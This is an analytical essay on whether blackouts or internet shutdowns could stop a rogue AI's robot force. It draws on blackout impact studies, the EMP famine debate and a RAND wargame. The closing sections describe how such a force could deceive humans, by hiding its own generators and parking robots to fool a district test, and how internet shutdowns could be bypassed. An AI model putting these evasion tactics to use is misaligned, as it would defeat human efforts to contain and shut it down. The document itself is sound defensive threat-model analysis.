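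Vermeer's test for a nuclear pulse is whether it would do more damage to the AI's ability to achieve its aims than to humanity's efforts to survive. The same test applies to a blackout. An attack that stopped 90% of the robots would fail the test if it also left people without the phones, fuel or computers they needed to deal with the other 10%. Vermeer made this point when warning about shielded robots and restored backups.

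A blackout stops robots sooner than it kills people, because a working robot's battery runs down within hours and most people can live without electricity for days. But the robots are undamaged and will start again once recharged, whereas people may die if, for example, their dialysis centre closes.

The length of the cut is therefore crucial, and it depends partly on the method. Grid operators who still control their equipment can switch off a district and restore it the next day, whereas bombs that destroy large transformers could leave it short of power for years. Bombing the shared grid makes sense only if the machines have taken over the controls or nobody can reach the switches.

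### What people lose in a long blackout

Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2010), in *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies*, worked out for the German parliament what would happen if several German states lost power for at least two weeks. They expected services to fail in roughly this order:

| Time without power | What fails |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Landline phones, electric trains, cash machines and most petrol stations. Mobile networks overload or shut down. |
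| About a day | Most farms run out of fuel for their emergency generators. Most doctors' surgeries and pharmacies close. |
| Two days | Nearly all food warehouses have lost their emergency power. |
| A few days | Shops run out of food. |
| One week | Medical care breaks down unless help arrives from outside. |

Water is one of the first problems when the power fails, because electric pumps raise it from the ground and push it through the pipes. Without them, it reaches only places downhill from the source. Most reservoirs and emergency generators can cover an outage of only a few hours. Germany had 5,200 emergency wells, or about one for every 16,000 people. Toilets stop flushing, sewage can escape where pumps fail, and disease becomes more likely. Fires also become more likely, because people try to cook and light their homes without electricity, and firefighters have less water to put them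 out.

Germany's food warehouses hold large stocks, but most of the food is frozen. On farms with thousands of pigs or chickens, many animals could die within hours if the ventilation failed. The government could release its grain reserves and set up communal kitchens, but officials would struggle to organise deliveries without working phones.

Hospitals have generators, so they can stay open longer than other medical services. They then take in patients from the nursing homes and dialysis centres that have to close. Insulin, donated blood and dialysis fluid run short during the first week.

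A winter blackout would also leave many homes cold, because even a gas boiler usually needs electricity for its pump and controls. The City of Aachen's *Power failure*, a page of advice for residents, warns that the heating won't start and recommends warm clothing and, for anyone with a stove, a supply of wood or coal.

Petermann and colleagues were describing a hypothetical disaster. The blackouts they drew on had lasted a few days at most, so their account of the second week is an informed guess. Ukrainians have lived through much longer shortages, but their electricity usually comes back for part of the day, which gives them a chance to charge phones and fill water containers.

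Even a short blackout can kill people. Most of Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours on 28 April 2025, and officials reported eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* compares deaths that week with the number expected for the season and weather. It estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain over the following two days (range 28 to 300), and finds that women aged 85 and over were particularly affected. Portugal had no clear increase. At the Spanish rate, a ten-hour blackout across the United States would kill about 1,200 people.

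### Would nine in ten Americans die?

A more alarming claim is that losing the grid could kill 90% of Americans within a year. It became widely known through a congressional hearing on 10 July 2008, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman from Maryland, had read an advance copy of the novel *One Second After*, in which a nuclear pulse shuts down the whole country and 90% of the population is dead a year later. He asked William Graham, chairman of the EMP Commission that Congress had set up to study the threat, whether this was realistic.

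Graham replied that the figure was "in the correct range". He said nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, and that most Americans don't produce their own food. He thought a basically rural economy could probably keep about 30 million people alive, a tenth of the population.

Critics have emphasized that Bartlett took the number from a novel, a point made in a WIRED article reposted by HITB. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* defends the commission and calls the claim that its warning came from the book a "preposterous falsehood." The transcript partly supports both sides, because the number was the novelist's but Graham gave a separate reason for believing it.

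That reason is weak, however. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860 but 76 million in 1900, when very few homes or farms had electricity, so a country without a grid can clearly feed more than 30 million. Modern Americans might not be able to do it at short notice, since the farmers of 1900 had millions of horses and knew how to work with them.

The claim still circulates with official backing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is US vulnerable to EMP attack?* reports that James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told Congress in 2014 that two-thirds of Americans would probably die, and that other experts put the loss closer to 90%. Some nuclear weapons specialists scorn the whole subject. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on arms control, calls the pulse "a laughably overhyped 'threat'". But that judgement is mainly about whether an enemy could or would carry out such an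 attack, rather than how people would eat if the grid failed.

In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) built a computer model that links the grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce, and traces how a failure in one reduces the food that reaches people. They checked it against the 2019 blackouts in Venezuela. When they modelled a cyberattack that badly damaged the American grid but allowed it to recover within weeks or months, they found that people would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if the country shared them fairly. If a nuclear electromagnetic pulse hit most of the continental United States and recovery took a year, there could be famine.

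So Graham was right to fear famine, though even a terrible famine could kill far fewer than nine people in ten. Most of the disagreement is about how long the grid would be off. Bartlett assumed that the pulse would destroy the large transformers and that replacing them would take about a year and a half. EPRI found that a single explosion would endanger very few of them, so a recovery in weeks or months is more likely, unless humans used dozens of explosions or bombed the transformers directly.

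Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues estimate in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* that if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure, crop yields would fall by 35% to 48% once stocks of supplies such as fertiliser ran out. Yields could fall by as much as 75% in some regions, but most African countries would lose less.

Other work is more hopeful. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, 2016) concludes that farming without industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) finds that nearly everyone could also have water, shelter and basic health care in the short and medium term. These are estimates of what is possible if people organise well, which would be much harder with hostile robots on the roads. The studies also aren't fully independent, since David Denkenberger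 worked on several of them, including the one that warns of famine.

Even a famine could pass Vermeer's test if the alternative was extinction and the blackout stopped the machines for good. The second condition is harder to meet. A year without electricity would do enormous harm to people, but a small force of machines with its own solar panels could survive it.

### Turning off the internet

Shutting down the internet would leave the electricity on but would still be very disruptive. Vermeer lists banking, traffic control, emergency services, military operations and the control systems of power and water companies among the things that now depend on it. The shutdown would make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself to new computers or coordinate the copies it already had. Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet and finds that each would probably shut down only part of it.

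One way to shut down the internet is to disrupt *routing*, the system that finds a path for each message. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, which exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. A small group of very large companies connects the rest. If all of these companies stopped announcing their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of them are outside the United States, so no single government could order all of them to stop. Automatic monitoring might also restore the routes, and a capable AI might route its messages through smaller networks that it controlled.

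Another is to disrupt *naming*, the system that turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, so one government could disrupt naming more easily than routing. The effect would be gradual because many computers keep copies of recent answers, but Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day.

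Shutting down the naming system would be a bad choice for humans. People need names because they can't remember long numbers, but software can store the numbers. The shutdown could therefore cut off most people while the machines went on communicating, which is the opposite of what the balance condition requires.

The third way is to disconnect the *cables and exchanges* that carry the traffic. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, and more than 600 are in use or planned. Networks connect to each other at more than 1,000 exchange points. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to matter. Disconnecting the busiest links would slow traffic badly and might isolate some regions, but the remaining traffic would go through smaller exchanges, satellites and private connections.

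A partial shutdown that slowed the internet could stop a force of remotely steered robots but barely affect one whose robots made their own decisions. If a centre steered a million robots and each sent back video at 5 megabits a second, the force would need 5 million megabits a second. If the robots made their own decisions and each received a one-kilobyte order every minute, the whole force would need only about 133 megabits a second, which a good home connection can provide.

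It would also delay copying without preventing it. A one-terabyte AI model would take about 13 minutes to copy over a fast connection of 10,000 megabits a second, and about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. That delay could help people who were ready to search the destination computers. But Vermeer points out that a shutdown only contains a rogue AI, and humans would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

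### Machines with a supply of their own

Large data centres already have some independence from the grid. Most keep diesel generators for blackouts, and some of the newest AI sites have gas turbines because they couldn't get a big enough grid connection in time. But both still need fuel from outside. A 100 MW data centre running on diesel would burn about 800,000 litres a day, or roughly 25 tanker loads.

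Gas turbines don't need tankers, but they usually depend on a pipeline that also supplies homes and ordinary power stations, so cutting off the gas would cut those off too. A data centre is separate from the shared supply only if it has its own gas field, a large solar farm with batteries, or something similar.

Communications are easier to separate than electricity. Vermeer notes that large internet companies have built private fibre networks and undersea cables that bypass the public exchanges. For now, people own and maintain these networks and could turn them off. A machine force that took over one of these networks could use it to link its data centres after the public internet went down, but it would need another way to reach robots in the field.

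Satellites could provide that link. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had close to 10,000 satellites in April 2026, according to *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026).

A network that large would be hard to destroy, but the service can fail with every satellite intact. In August 2025 a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats drifting off California for almost an hour. The Navy was testing them for a possible war with China. Jeans also found an internal report that Starlink had struggled, in tests the previous April, to carry the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once.

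The boats had their own fuel but still could not operate without a link. They are weak evidence about a force designed to work without one, because the Navy wanted people to stay in contact with them. Service also returned within an hour, and a deliberate shutdown would have to last much longer.

American, Ukrainian and Russian forces have all come to depend on Starlink, as heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* reports, and Ukraine is now launching its own satellites. Turning Starlink off to stop a machine force would also cut off the soldiers fighting that force. But one company can shut it down without firing a missile. Jeans mentions an earlier Reuters report that Musk had unexpectedly cut off Ukrainian troops during an offensive.

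### The Robot Insurgency exercise

An exercise at RAND showed that even experienced officials would find it difficult to decide whether to cut the shared supply. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played senior advisers to the American president. Each run lasted about two hours.

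In the first half, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible.

The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess would have done serious harm.

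The players suggested steps that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. All of these are much narrower than a national blackout.

In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals. The players now wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far.

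Players in every run wanted to be able to shut down particular machines and leave the rest running, but they doubted the government could do it. Officials would need to know which systems were in use and get help from the many companies, some foreign, that made and ran them. Some players thought the off switches would have to be physical, because a compromised machine might ignore an order sent over a network. They also wanted backup systems for food, finance and health care, and plans that would avoid catastrophic effects on the public.

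Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, but others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

An exercise like this can't establish which response would work, because its designers decided in advance how the attack would unfold. Vermeer was also one of the report's authors, so the report isn't independent support for his other paper. Still, the exercise shows how doubt could delay a government's response by a week. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. A force that used that week to capture generators and private networks would be much less vulnerable to a blackout afterward.

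### Three forces facing the same blackout

Suppose a force of 100,000 robots is at war with a country of 50 million people. While the electricity and phones work, the country's troops can destroy 5,000 robots a day, so they need 20 days to defeat the force. The government is considering a national blackout.

If the force depends entirely on the shared supply, all of its robots stop within about five hours of their last charge. The troops then have to remove the batteries before the power returns. If one team can disable 60 stalled robots a day, 1,000 teams can disable the whole force in less than two days. People suffer, and some die, but most hospitals still have emergency power and many shops still have food. This blackout would pass Vermeer's test, as long as the troops knew where the robots were and had their own fuel and radios.

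If 40% of the robots have generators or solar panels, the blackout leaves 40,000 in action. Suppose it also halves the number that the troops can destroy each day, because the troops depend on the same phones and petrol stations as everyone else. They would then need 16 days to destroy the remaining robots, compared with 20 days to destroy all of them without a blackout. The war would be four days shorter, but the country would go more than two weeks without power, and medical care would break down after the first week. The troops would also have to disable the 60,000 stalled robots before anyone could safely turn the power back on.

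If the troops had stocked their own fuel, generators and radios beforehand, they could still destroy 5,000 robots a day and finish in eight days. The government could also black out only the districts where the robots charge, so that hospitals and food warehouses elsewhere could support the people in those districts.

If the robot force is entirely separate from the shared supply, cutting the public supply would be a serious mistake. The blackout wouldn't stop any robots, and it would halve the troops' rate, so the war would last 40 days instead of 20.

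But humans can attack a separate power supply without cutting off their own homes. If one power station served all 100,000 robots and nobody else, bombing it would be an easy decision. If the robots used scattered solar arrays, the difficulty would be reaching them all rather than weighing the military gain against harm to civilians.

A machine force would have a reason to stay connected to the public grid even after it no longer needed to, since people would hesitate to bomb power stations they needed themselves. It could keep its own generators hidden as a reserve. Humans might then black out the country because they believed the force depended on the grid, and find that it could run without it.

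They could reduce this risk by switching off power to one district for a day and watching the robots there. If most were still working the next morning, they would have to be using spare batteries or another power source, and a national blackout would probably be a mistake. If they all stopped, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a robot force that recognised the test could park its robots until the power returned.
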